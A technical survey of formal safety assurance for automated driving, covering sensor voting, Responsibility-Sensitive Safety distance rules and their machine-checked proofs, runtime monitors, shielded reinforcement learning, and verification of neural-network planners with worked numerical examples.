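There is little direct evidence on c for real cars. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) studied neural networks that recognize three-dimensional digits, using different viewing directions to represent different sensors. It concludes that independence can't be assumed even when the networks use different data. According to the study, these findings do not transfer directly to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ from one another much more than two views of a digit do.

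Those sensors share some causes of failure. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, classify sensor faults by origin and cite separate studies in which temperature disturbed the calibration of automotive lidar and radar. A hot day could therefore affect two of the three votes. They also report that public datasets on difficult conditions mostly cover weather and contain few hardware, calibration, software or combined faults. Their toolkit can add 94 kinds of fault to recorded sensor data, which could help test how well voting works when several sensors degrade together, but not how often that happens on the road.

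Different sensors may also be unable to measure the same things. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes "incomplete multisensor redundancy", in which each sensor provides only part of the information the car needs. Radar, for instance, can't detect the colour of a traffic light, so it can't help determine whether the light is red.

BMW's safety framework for its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams without the driver watching the road, starts from the assumption that sensors fail independently. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) gives a simplified example in which three sensors miss a pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 encounters. If the failures are independent, a two-out-of-three vote fails with probability 1.1 × 10^−5. Reaching the same estimate by testing the whole system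 would take about 100,000 encounters. Without assuming independence, 1,000 encounters with no joint failure would show only that the joint failure rate is below about 3 × 10^−3.

Werling and colleagues then model dependence explicitly with a Bayesian network, a graph that records which factors influence which. Rain, for example, shortens the distance at which the car detects obstacles and also makes the road slippery, so treating the two effects as independent can underestimate the risk. In rain, a car under RSS needs a longer safe distance but detects obstacles later.

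### Building uncertainty into the check

If engineers can bound the measurement errors, they can add a margin to the safe distance. Suppose the measured gap may be wrong by 2 m and the front car's speed by 1 m/s. In the worst case the front car is doing 29 m/s, for which the safe distance is 45.5 m, so the measured gap must be at least 47.5 m. The theorem then holds for every error within those bounds. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* points to versions of the rules that tolerate errors in position and recognition. This margin does not help if the system fails to detect a car.

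*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) explains that perceptual-uncertainty-aware RSS (PURSS) compares the actions RSS permits in the perceived scene with those it permits in the true scene. An action permitted only in the perceived scene is a potential safety risk. To avoid such actions while driving, a car using PURSS can consider a range of scenes that contains the true one with, say, 99.9% probability, and take only actions that are safe in all of them. Each action is then safe with at least that probability. At ten decisions a second, however, the true scene could still fall outside the range for an average of one decision every 100 seconds.

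A check can also use the probabilities directly. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) multiply the planner's probability of choosing each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescale the results to add up to 1. In their example, there is an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9, so accelerating is safe with probability 0.28. If the planner accelerated half the time and all its other actions were safe, this method would reduce the probability of accelerating from 50% to 22%. According to the model, the new policy is never less safe than the old one, but it can still accelerate towards a probable obstacle. A check that enforces a fixed limit on risk would have to block the action.

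*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that blocks an action unless it is acceptable for every state in a set of estimates. The set comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that sizes the set so that it contains the true state with a chosen probability. In tests on a simulated robot that follows the centre line of an airport taxiway, the robot generally failed less often than with a shield that used a single estimate. But when the chosen probability was raised from 95% to 99% or more, the sets grew and the robot was very likely to get stuck with no permitted action. A car with no permitted action would have to use its fallback manoeuvre.

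The conformal guarantee requires the test images to resemble those the robot meets in use, but the shield itself changes where the robot goes and therefore what it sees. Scarbro and colleagues leave a full safety guarantee to future work. The PAC condition of 2017 has a similar weakness, since it relies on scenes from human driving.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) estimates perception error rates separately for each true state, so it doesn't matter how often the system visits each one. It uses labelled data to calculate a confidence interval for every error rate. The shield then tracks the range of probabilities for each state that is consistent with the observations so far.

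Their two-state example is easy to put in driving terms. Suppose the lane ahead is clear with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and the camera reports that it is clear. The camera gives this report with probability 0.7 to 0.9 if the lane really is clear, and 0.2 to 0.4 if it is blocked. The lowest probability that the lane is clear is now

(0.4 × 0.7)/(0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54

and the highest, by the same calculation with the opposite extremes, is 0.87. If moving forward is safe only in a clear lane, and the shield requires a probability of at least 0.6, it blocks the move.

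The guarantee covers a limited number of steps and holds with a chosen confidence in the labelled data. In four simulated tasks, the shield and its variants were safer than existing methods. The full version needs too much computation for the largest models, and a faster version that uses sampling does not have the same guarantee. New conditions, such as heavier rain than in the labelled data, could push the true error rates outside the intervals.

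Like the majority vote, the method assumes independence, in this case between successive observations of the same state. If the lane starts with a 50% probability of being clear, ten reports of a clear lane would raise even the lowest estimate to 99.6%, although a single smear of mud on the lens could have caused all ten.

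## Checking the proof and the code by machine

The 2017 RSS paper proves its theorems in prose, where a reader can easily miss a faulty step. In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Ichiro Hasuo warns that people are likely to make errors in handwritten proofs about complex driving scenarios. A theorem prover is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated assumptions by fixed logical rules. Hasuo cites an attempt that found no fully automatic tool suited to RSS, and he recommends interactive provers, in which a person supplies the ideas and the program checks the steps.

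### A faulty step in the original proof

In *Modeling and Analysing Cyber-Physical Systems in HOL-CSP*, Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff rebuilt the proof about following distances in the prover Isabelle/HOL and found that parts of the original argument fail. In their summary, the original argument is that if both cars brake during a short interval, and the front car is ahead at the beginning and at the end, the cars cannot have collided in between.

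An example shows the mistake. A car travelling at 20 m/s is half a metre behind one travelling at 17 m/s. The rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 2 m/s². After one second the calculated gap is half a metre again, but after half a second the rear car's calculated position is 25 cm past the front car's rear bumper. Cars that obey RSS never get this close at these speeds, so the theorem is still true, but it needs a different proof.

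The Isabelle proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step of the drive preserves. With x_r and x_f for the positions of the rear and front cars, the rear car must be behind the front car and

x_r + v_r²/(2 a_min,brake) < x_f + v_f²/(2 a_max,brake)

The invariant means that if both cars began braking now, the rear car as gently as the rules allow and the front car as hard as they allow, the rear car would stop behind the front car. When both cars in the running example travel at 30 m/s, the invariant requires a gap of only 18.75 m. The safe distance is 41.8 m because it also allows for the half-second response time. In the worst case, the rear car speeds up to 31.5 m/s during that time, the front car slows to 26 m/s, and the gap shrinks to 40.4 m, which is just the gap the invariant requires at the new speeds.

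Crisafulli and colleagues also found that the original proof uses the response time as the length of its intervals. The response time is a property of the car, whereas the proof should work for any shorter interval between observations. They had to state several other assumptions explicitly:

- Every car knows the exact position, speed and acceleration of all the others.
- A car's acceleration stays constant between decisions, and no other force affects it.
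- Cars identify other road users correctly and stay in their lanes.
- Everyone follows the same driving strategy.

The proof of the invariant takes 700 lines. Extending it from two cars to any number in a lane takes only about 100 more, which supports the original paper's claim that this step is easy.

### Differential dynamic logic

A car is a hybrid system, because its position and speed change continuously while its computer makes decisions at separate moments. Differential dynamic logic, or dL, describes both in one language, and the prover KeYmaera X checks proofs written in it. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, give a small example about a train that must stop before a point e. The same model fits a car approaching a stop line. The car is at position x with speed v. It can brake at B or accelerate at A, and it makes a new decision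 at least every T seconds. The claim to prove is

Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe

The square brackets mean "after every possible run of this program", and the star means "repeated any number of times". The formula therefore means that if Init is true at the start, Safe is true however many times the car decides and moves.

| Part | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Init | x + v²/(2B) ≤ e | The car can still stop before the line. |
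| Ctrl | (a := −B) ∪ (?(x + vT + ½AT² + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e); a := A) | The car brakes or, if the test after the question mark is true, may accelerate. |
| Plant | t := 0; {x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0} | The car moves with the chosen acceleration for up to T seconds and never reverses. |
| Safe | x ≤ e | The car has not crossed the line. |

The symbol ∪ allows any of the permitted options, so the proof covers every planner that picks among them. With A = 2 m/s², B = 5 m/s² and T = 0.5 s, a car at 10 m/s needs 10 m to stop. It may accelerate only if the line is at least 17.35 m away.

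Init serves as the invariant. The quantity x + v²/(2B) changes at the rate v + va/B. When the car brakes, a = −B and this rate is zero, so Init stays true. When the car accelerates, the quantity grows, but the test has already shown that it will not exceed e within T seconds. Init also implies Safe, which completes the proof.

### The KeYmaera X proofs of RSS

In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Megan Strauss and Stefan Mitsch applied this pattern to two cars in one lane. The cars drive freely while the gap is safe and respond properly when it is not. Using the same invariant as the Isabelle proof, they proved in KeYmaera X that the rear car never passes the front one. The arithmetic could in principle have been finished automatically, but that would have taken too long, so they split the problem into simpler inequalities.

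A second theorem covers cars driving towards each other. Unlike the original rule, it uses the same minimum braking rate for both cars. The two theorems are separate, and a car can move from one situation to the other only by stopping and changing gear. Formalizing the rules made this condition explicit, as well as the requirement that a_min,brake be less than a_max,brake.

Strauss and Mitsch also proved that the safe distances are optimal. If the initial gap is any shorter than the safe distance, some behaviour the model permits ends in a collision. A shorter safe distance would therefore require different assumptions.

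Crisafulli and colleagues made such a change in RSS+, which replaces the greatest possible acceleration in the formula with the acceleration the car actually chooses, and they proved this variant safe too. With their own parameter values, a response time of one second and a speed of 130 km/h, the distance for a car that holds its speed falls from 114 m to 89 m. With a response time of 0.03 seconds, which they consider typical of an automated system, it falls only from 55 m to 54 m. They assumed that no other force affects the car, so the proof does not resolve Intel's objection about downhill slopes.

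A machine-checked theorem applies to the file the prover checked, which may differ from the printed paper. *Slow Down, Move Over* contains several misprints. One formula, as printed, would require the front car to accelerate hard during an emergency because a minus sign is missing, although the text gives the correct rule. An engineer should therefore work from the prover's file.

Strauss and Mitsch left sideways motion to future research because a car can reverse its sideways movement without stopping to change gear. Crisafulli and colleagues proved a sideways version for any number of cars side by side. It was their most complex proof and required 64 cases, although the original paper presents this extension as straightforward. They are still working on combining the two directions and on curved lanes and crossings.

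### From permissive rules to running code

A program must choose one acceleration from the range a model permits. Strauss and Mitsch use refinement to extend the model's safety proof to such a program. A controller refines a model if the model can also reach every state the controller can reach, so anything proved safe about the model's states holds for the controller too. They proved refinement for a simple case in which, during free driving, the rear car always accelerates as hard as possible and the front car always brakes as hard as possible. This case is useful for testing but impractical for real driving.

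A complete program also needs a fixed rule for the boundary between free driving and the proper response, a fixed length for each decision cycle and a fixed number of cycles. Strauss and Mitsch translate the result into Python and prove that the Python program reaches only states that the source program could reach. This proof is in prose, and it treats the computer's floating-point numbers as exact real numbers, so rounding could let a gap that is slightly too short pass the test. Strauss and Mitsch suggest interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors, as a solution.

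They then ran simulations. In one, the rear car had a faulty controller that kept accelerating for one step after it should have begun to brake. An automatic monitor raised an alarm at that step, and braking then would have prevented the collision that followed. In another, two cars approaching each other head-on stopped much closer together with a response time of 1 second than with 6. These simulations illustrate the method and involve neither a real car nor a learned planner.

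Engineers can also use a proof to decide what to test on the road. Crisafulli and colleagues identified four classes of test by looking for the points where their proof needed a different argument, since a controller may also behave differently there. In all four, the gap starts out shorter than the safe distance but long enough to satisfy the invariant. In one class, the front car is so slow that it may stop within the response time. The researchers have not yet extended the proof to C code that could control a car.

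### Reaching a goal safely

Goal-aware RSS, which also guarantees that the car completes its manoeuvre, needs proofs about sequences of actions. Hasuo and colleagues developed a logic for these proofs. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* explains its main advantage. If one program leads from condition A to condition B, and another from B to C, running them in order leads from A to C. Engineers can therefore prove each stage of the earlier pull-over manoeuvre separately.

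*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* extends the logic to statements of the form A : [P] α [Q] : G. The new part, A, is an assumption that must hold throughout the manoeuvre, and G is what the program guarantees throughout. Writing the pull-over manoeuvre in this form brought out conditions that an informal description could easily omit:

- The car is sure to reach its stopping place only if all the other cars keep a constant speed. If one of them changes speed, the car falls back to ordinary RSS, which still prevents collisions but may not bring it to the right place.
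- The proof for this fallback has to assume that cars behind keep their own safe distance.
- Before a lane change, the car must check the safe distance in the lane it is about to enter as well as in its own.
- A car that can switch back to its original controller might keep switching forever. The designers must limit the number of switches, or use timers to prevent this.

The researchers implemented the two-layer design and found in experiments that it stayed safe and reached the goal when this was possible.

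### Obligations that distances do not express

Some RSS rules set out drivers' duties to each other, which ordinary temporal logics handle badly. If "the car must give way" means that it necessarily gives way, then its failure to do so is a contradiction, and the logic can't express what should happen next. Deontic logic avoids this by treating obligations separately from facts. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) used it in *Algorithmic Ethics* to examine what the RSS rules imply, and found three problems.

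The rule "right of way is given, not taken" forbids drivers from taking priority but doesn't require anyone to give it, so traffic could come to a standstill. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas add a duty for the drivers as a group to let someone go.

Their first attempt to formalize the prohibition also implied, absurdly, that a car sliding into a junction on a wet road and unable to stop had to make everyone else give way. They replaced it with a rule that a car does not proceed unless it has been granted priority.

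The third problem is that each car in the star-shape calculation considers only its own possible collisions. A driver might brake repeatedly until the car behind also brakes and a third car runs into it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas argue that RSS allows the first driver not to refrain from contributing to this crash. In their logic, not refraining from an action is equivalent to doing it, so RSS would permit drivers to help cause other people's crashes. This conclusion depends on treating the absence of a duty in RSS as permission. Even without that assumption, the calculation leaves out crashes that a driver helps cause between other cars, as in the earlier case of the car that swerves and reveals a stationary vehicle.

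### Detecting when the model no longer fits

A proof about a model does not apply to a car whose brakes are weaker than the model assumes. ModelPlex, a tool in the KeYmaera X family, turns a proved model into a monitor that can detect such differences. The monitor checks whether any run of the model leads from one measured state of the car to the next. ModelPlex does most of the logical work in advance and produces an arithmetic formula, which the car's computer evaluates using the measured values.

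In the stop-line example, a car that brakes from 10 m/s at 5 m/s² should be travelling at 7.5 m/s after half a second. If the speedometer shows 8.5 m/s, no run of the model matches the measurements, and the monitor raises an alarm. A similar formula checks the controller's decisions. For RSS, the formula holds if the gap is at least the safe distance and the accelerations are within their limits, or if the cars are responding properly.

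The alarm comes only after the traffic has stopped matching the model, which may be too late. In the earlier crash example, the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed maximum of 8 m/s². A monitor with accurate measurements every 0.1 seconds could detect this after one step. If the rear car then began braking at 6 m/s², it would stop about 7 m short of the front car. But if delays in the computer and brakes used up the whole half-second response time, the rear car would still crash at 42 km/h.

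### Learning within a proved model

In 2018 Nathan Fulton and André Platzer combined these monitors with reinforcement learning in a method they called justified speculative control. While the measurements match the model, the learner may choose only actions that the proof permits. If the measurements stop matching, the learner may try other actions to return to conditions that the model covers, but the proof does not guarantee safety until they match again.

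This method needs an accurate model from the beginning. If engineers have only a cautious one, the shield will always make the system drive cautiously. Feng and colleagues address this with adaptive shields, whose proofs use adjustable bounds instead of fixed values. Engineers prove once that the shield is safe for every permitted bound. Measurements then tighten the bounds while the system runs, so the shield can permit more actions.

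Suppose the car in the stop-line example commands braking of 5 m/s², but engineers can initially guarantee only 60% of that, or 3 m/s². From 10 m/s, the car must allow 16.7 m to stop. If measurements later show that the brakes deliver at least 90% of the commanded braking, 11.1 m is enough.

Measurements contain noise, so each new bound could be wrong. Suppose the noise has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s², and the permitted probability of error is one in a million. A bound based on one measurement then needs a margin of 0.48 m/s², but one based on the average of 25 independent measurements needs only 0.095 m/s². Each update adds to the total probability of failure, which has a fixed limit. Once the total reaches that limit, the shield keeps its existing bounds.

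The system can learn which measurements to combine and when to use its budget, but the component that makes these choices has no access to the measured values, because it might otherwise select only the favourable ones. Poor choices waste the budget but do not weaken the guarantee.

Feng and colleagues tested the method in simulation on trains, a robot that has to find a bridge across a river at night, and an aircraft avoiding another plane. They compared it with an unshielded learner and with a shield whose bounds never changed:

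| Task | Reward: no shield | Reward: fixed shield | Reward: adaptive shield | Training crashes: no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 110.7 |
| Train on varied tracks, irregular slopes and low noise | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 102.7 |
| Train on varied tracks, regular slopes and high noise | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94.3 |
| Robot crossing a river | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 325.7 |
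| Aircraft avoiding another plane | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987.0 |

Neither kind of shield allowed any crashes, as the theorem predicts when a simulator satisfies its assumptions. The adaptive shield recovered much of the reward lost with the fixed shield. The robot could not learn its task with the fixed shield. Shielding added at most 15% to the computing time for training.

Using the method in a car would require assumptions that fit roads. The simplest train model assumes that the relation between commanded and actual acceleration never changes, which is false for brakes that overheat. Another version lets the slope of the track vary with position, but no faster than a known rate. Grip can change much more abruptly when a car drives onto ice.

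### What remains unproved

No theorem prover can establish that a model matches a real car. In the RSS models described here, sensors are perfect and acceleration is constant between decisions. Strauss and Mitsch point out that including tyre friction would make the equations of motion much harder to reason about. A monitor can detect some mismatches as they occur, but it cannot rule them out in advance.

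The proofs also do not cover the software and hardware that run the code. The Python theorem excludes the interpreter, the processor and the timing of the brakes, and even a correct program fails if its command arrives late.

Many of the rules have no machine-checked proof either. The deontic formalization, for instance, omits the rules on hidden road users and evasive action. Hasuo notes that RSS needs a separate rule and proof for each driving scenario, and that the number of scenarios is huge.

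## Verifying the learned network itself

The safety theorem for the run-time check holds for every planner, so it gives no information about what a particular network has learned. To prove something about the network, engineers have to analyse its trained weights. Mobileye has published no trained Q-network for its 2017 planner, so the evidence comes from smaller networks for cruise control, aircraft and robots.

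### Two questions about a Q-network

A planner with a Q-network chooses π(s) = argmax Q(s, a), the action with the highest value in state s.

Single-step verification, which Marzari and colleagues call step-wise, concerns one decision. Engineers pick a region X of input states and a forbidden action b, then ask:

*Is there a state s in X for which Q(s, b) ≥ Q(s, a) for every other action a?*

If there is no such state, the network never chooses b in X. At each state in X, some other action must have a higher value than b, but that action can differ from state to state.

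Multi-step verification adds a model of how the world moves. The next state is s_{t+1} = f(s_t, π(s_t), w_t), where w_t is what the other road users do at step t, and the model limits w_t to a set W. The question becomes:

*Is there a starting state s_0 in X_0, and a sequence w_0, w_1, … in W, that leads to a collision at some step t?*

A negative answer for every t up to T proves safety for T steps, and a negative answer for all t proves it for a drive of any length.

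A network that passes the first test can still fail the second. For example, it might never accelerate within 12 m of the car ahead, but reach that distance while closing at 20 m/s. To avoid a collision, it would then have to brake at 16.7 m/s², which is more than a car's brakes can deliver.

### Intervals through a small network

Here is an invented Q-network with two inputs, the gap g to the car ahead in metres and the closing speed c in m/s. It has two hidden neurons. Each one adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU (rectified linear unit):

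h₁ = max(0, g − c)

h₂ = max(0, g + c)

Q(accelerate) = 2h₁ − h₂

Q(brake) = 10

When both neurons are active, Q(accelerate) equals g − 3c, so it rises with the gap and falls with the closing speed. The car accelerates only if this value is above 10.

Suppose engineers want to prove that the car never accelerates when the gap is 4 to 8 m and the closing speed 2 to 4 m/s. Interval propagation carries these ranges through the network one layer at a time:

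1. The smallest possible g − c is 4 − 4 = 0 and the largest is 8 − 2 = 6, so h₁ lies between 0 and 6.
2. In the same way, h₂ lies between 6 and 12.
3. Q(accelerate) is therefore at most 2 × 6 − 6 = 6.

Braking is always worth 10, so the car never accelerates in this region. A few sums have covered infinitely many states.

If the gap can instead range from 0 to 12 m, the largest h₁ is 10 and the smallest h₂ is 2, so the upper bound is 2 × 10 − 2 = 18. This is above 10, so it does not prove the property. The property is still true, because the actual maximum is 6, at a gap of 12 m and a closing speed of 2 m/s. The bound is too loose because it combines the h₁ of a car 12 m away with the h₂ of a car 0 m away.

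### Splitting, linear bounds and exact solvers

The usual remedy is to split the region and try again on each part:

| Gap | Largest h₁ | Smallest h₂ | Upper bound on Q(accelerate) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–12 m | 10 | 2 | 18 | Undecided |
| 0–6 m | 4 | 2 | 6 | Proved |
| 6–12 m | 10 | 8 | 12 | Undecided |
| 6–9 m | 7 | 8 | 6 | Proved |
| 9–12 m | 10 | 11 | 9 | Proved |

Two splits complete the proof. If the region extended to 20 m, no number of splits would be enough, because the network actually accelerates at 20 m and 2 m/s, where the value is 14. A verifier should then return this state as a counterexample.

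Splitting takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs. Eight nearby cars with six quantities each give 48 inputs, and halving the range of every input once creates 2^48 regions, or about 280 trillion. Verifiers therefore split selected inputs, or split on the behaviour of individual neurons instead.

They also use better bounds. Linear relaxation bounds each neuron by straight-line functions of the inputs and so keeps track of the fact that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same gap. For gaps of 0 to 12 m, g − c lies between −4 and 10. Over that range, max(0, g − c) never rises above the straight line from 0 at −4 to 10 at 10, so h₁ ≤ (10/14)(g − c + 4). Since h₂ is exactly g + c here, this gives

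Q(accelerate) ≤ (3g − 17c + 40)/7

The right-hand side is largest at 12 m and 2 m/s, where it equals 6. This proves the property without any splitting.

An exact solver relies on the two modes of a ReLU, which either passes its input on or returns zero. Once the solver fixes the mode of every neuron, the network is a linear function and standard methods can answer the question. A network with 300 neurons has 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, combinations of modes. Good solvers rule out most of them without examining each individually, but no known method avoids exponential running time in every case.

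### Why the problem is NP-hard

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that shows where the difficulty comes from. The benchmark translates 3-SAT, a classic hard problem in logic, into questions about ReLU networks. In 3-SAT, the task is to determine whether a set of variables can be assigned true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied. An example of a clause is "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃".

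If 1 means true and 0 means false, the neuron max(0, 1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃) outputs 1 when the clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" fails and 0 when it holds. The network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, and excluding these takes two more neurons per variable. For instance, max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. With n variables and m clauses, m + 2n hidden neurons are enough. The network then has an input that meets the output conditions exactly when the logic problem has a solution.

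A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. But NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so a network trained to follow cars may be much easier to verify than one built to encode a 3-SAT problem.

Finding every unsafe input is even harder. Marzari and colleagues report that an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the unsafe inputs of an aircraft collision-avoidance network, while a sampling-based method covered 90.5% of them in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. Developers can use the sampling-based map to see where to retrain the network, but it does not prove that the rest of the input space is safe.

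### The scale of current tools

Research groups compare their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. In July 2026 the main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 questions (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation with splitting and runs on graphics processors. It also won in 2025, when it settled 2,575 questions in the main track, 1,493 with proofs and 1,082 with counterexamples. Second place in 2026 went to Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

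The benchmark closest to a Q-learning planner is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs, 300 neurons and five outputs, and the system gives the advice with the lowest output. The original verification took from seconds to days per question, and some runs never finished. By 2025 the competition allowed 116 seconds per question.

Some competition networks are far larger. One image classifier has 138 million parameters, but the properties to be verified concern small changes to particular images, in some cases to a single pixel. A driving property such as "never accelerate at short range" covers a much larger share of the possible inputs. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) verified properties over a network's full input range, and their largest network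 had 270 ReLUs. By comparison, the self-play driving networks intended for Tartu have about 600,000 parameters.

Marzari and colleagues list transformers and networks with memory among the open problems in verification. A planner that uses past motion to judge whether a driver is about to cut in may need one of these designs.

Verifiers can also be wrong. In 2025, three of the seven tools gave incorrect answers or failed to supply a required counterexample, 62 times in total. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that, because of rounding, violated the property on one computer but not on another. For 2026 the organizers standardized the software used to check counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline results repeatable but does not show what exact arithmetic would give. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may therefore not cover what a car's processor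 computes when two Q-values are almost equal.

### Following the network and the car together

To verify several steps, a tool can calculate a reachable set for each one, which contains every state the car could be in after that step. If none of these sets contains a collision, the car is safe up to the last step calculated. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) also describes the reverse calculation, which starts from the collisions and works backwards to all the states that could lead to one.

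The exact set is usually too complicated to calculate, so tools enclose it in a simpler shape. Suppose the invented network makes one decision per second and the car ahead keeps a constant speed. Accelerating raises the closing speed by 1 m/s each second, and braking lowers it by 6 m/s. The gap starts between 18 and 20 m with a closing speed of 3 m/s, so the network accelerates if the gap is above 19 m and otherwise brakes. A simple tool might keep only one range for the gap and one for the closing speed, and allow both actions whenever either is possible somewhere in those ranges:

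| Time | Actual gaps | Calculated gaps | Actual closing speeds | Calculated closing speeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 15.5–16.5 m or 18–19 m | 14.5 to 20 m | 4 or −3 m/s | −3 to 4 m/s |
| 2 s | 14.5–15.5 m or 20.5–21.5 m | 10 to 26 m | −2 m/s | −9 to 5 m/s |
| 3 s | 16–17 m or 22–23 m | 4.5 to 38 m | −1 m/s | −15 to 6 m/s |
| 4 s | 16.5–17.5 m or 22.5–23.5 m | −2 to 56 m | 0 m/s | −21 to 7 m/s |

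The actual gap never falls below 14 m, but after four seconds the calculated range includes a collision. At each step the tool adds combinations that cannot occur, such as a car that has braked and is still closing quickly. It then carries these combinations into the next step, where they produce more. Manganaris and colleagues call this accumulation of error the wrapping effect.

More flexible shapes, smaller starting regions and calculations that span several steps reduce the error but require more computation. According to Manganaris and colleagues, methods that propagate sets in this way need a highly accurate model of the system and have mostly succeeded on small simulated problems, such as quadcopters and simplified cars. Marzari and colleagues note that multi-step verification has no standard benchmarks, which makes it hard to compare tools or measure progress.

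### Replacing the horizon with a proved driving model

Teuber and colleagues avoid following the car through time. They start from a driving model proved safe in differential dynamic logic, the language of the KeYmaera X proofs, and reduce the multi-step question to a single-step one:

1. The proof supplies an invariant that stays true as long as the controller keeps to a set of permitted accelerations. It also shows that no collision can happen while the invariant holds.
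2. ModelPlex, the tool that generates run-time monitors, turns the permitted accelerations into a formula.
3. A network verifier searches for a state that satisfies the invariant but in which the network picks an acceleration outside the permitted set.
4. If no such state exists, the invariant survives every decision, so the car never collides, however long the trip.

In Teuber and colleagues' cruise-control example, the invariant requires the gap to be positive and at least v²/(2B), where v is the relative speed and B the strongest braking. Most verifiers accept only linear conditions, so they cannot handle the squared speed. Their tool, N³V, approximates the curve with straight pieces and then tests any apparent counterexamples against the original formula. For one network, it discarded 1,889 regions of false counterexamples this way.

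Their networks gave these results:

| Network | ReLUs | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, first version | 4 layers of 64 | 87 s | Unsafe on about 3% of inputs |
| Cruise control, retrained | 4 layers of 64 | 124 s | Safe except at very small gaps |
| Aircraft avoidance, after "do not climb" or "do not descend" | 6 layers of 45 | 17–21 min | Safe |
| Aircraft avoidance, after six other kinds of advice | 6 layers of 45 | 3.7–5.5 h | Unsafe |

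The aircraft results assume that the other aircraft is in level flight. In one counterexample, the network issues a climb advisory and then a descend advisory, which leads to a near-collision six seconds later.

For the cruise-control network, the tool listed all the unsafe regions, and simulation confirmed that some of them led to crashes. Teuber and colleagues then retrained the network, starting about 13% of its practice runs in those regions. After two rounds, only gaps below 0.08 at low relative speeds remained unproved, and they propose an emergency brake for these cases. The example is a demonstration, not a realistic model of a car. Its maximum braking of 100 would be about ten times gravity if the units were metres and seconds.

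Tools that track the car's state over time did much worse on the same network. Only NNV proved anything, and it took 711 seconds to prove the car safe for 0.1 seconds of driving from 0.009% of the states that N³V covered.

A third experiment shows how much testing can miss. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind, and it completed 30,000 time steps without a crash. Verification then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. These actions caused crashes only after particular sequences of gusts, which random wind almost never produced.

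### Certifying a small controller in place of a large planner

Many newer planners are generative models, which produce whole trajectories and can have millions of parameters. In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) train a small network to steer the vehicle along any trajectory it is given. They then take one trajectory from the planner and use the vehicle's equations of motion to verify how the small network follows it, without verifying the planner itself. The proof covers a range of starting positions and any disturbance up to a stated size.

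Most of the tracking controllers have two hidden layers of 8 neurons. They are deliberately small because larger controllers, though they followed the trajectory more closely, made the calculated reachable sets bigger. For a planner with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, the calculated set grew without limit while the real trajectories stayed close together.

Over 100 time steps, the calculation took between 52 and 123 seconds for a wheeled robot and a quadcopter moving in two dimensions, and 2,153 seconds for a quadcopter moving in three. In one test, a million random simulations of a quadcopter produced only seven collisions with an obstacle, while the reachable set revealed the danger immediately by overlapping the obstacle. The set is too large by design, so an overlap doesn't prove that a collision can happen, but the simulations showed that one could in this case.

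The calculation is slow, so the method builds a library of certified trajectories in advance. When the planner proposes a new trajectory, the vehicle follows the most similar one in the library. With a diffusion model as the planner, 78.5% of 126 proposed trajectories were safe as proposed, and 94.4% were safe when the small controller followed them. Nath and colleagues certified 100% safety for the same starting region, but this is by design, because the library contains only trajectories that passed verification.

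The tests used robots and quadcopters, with obstacles in known positions. In traffic, the obstacles are other cars, and a certified path is useful only while it stays clear of everywhere they might go. Checking stored reachable sets against a new arrangement of obstacles took 0.12 seconds, slightly longer than the 0.1 seconds between plans in the 2017 design. On a road, the check would also have to cover each car's possible movements.

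### Other drivers and retraining

Every multi-step proof depends on W, the set of actions other road users may take. Teuber and colleagues' cruise-control model assumes that the car in front drives at a constant speed, so two cars at the same speed satisfy the invariant at any gap above zero, even half a metre. The Isabelle proof of RSS assumes that the front car may brake at up to 8 m/s², and requires a gap of 18.75 m when both cars travel at 30 m/s. A network could therefore be fully verified against the cruise-control model and still hit the car in front the first time that car braked hard.

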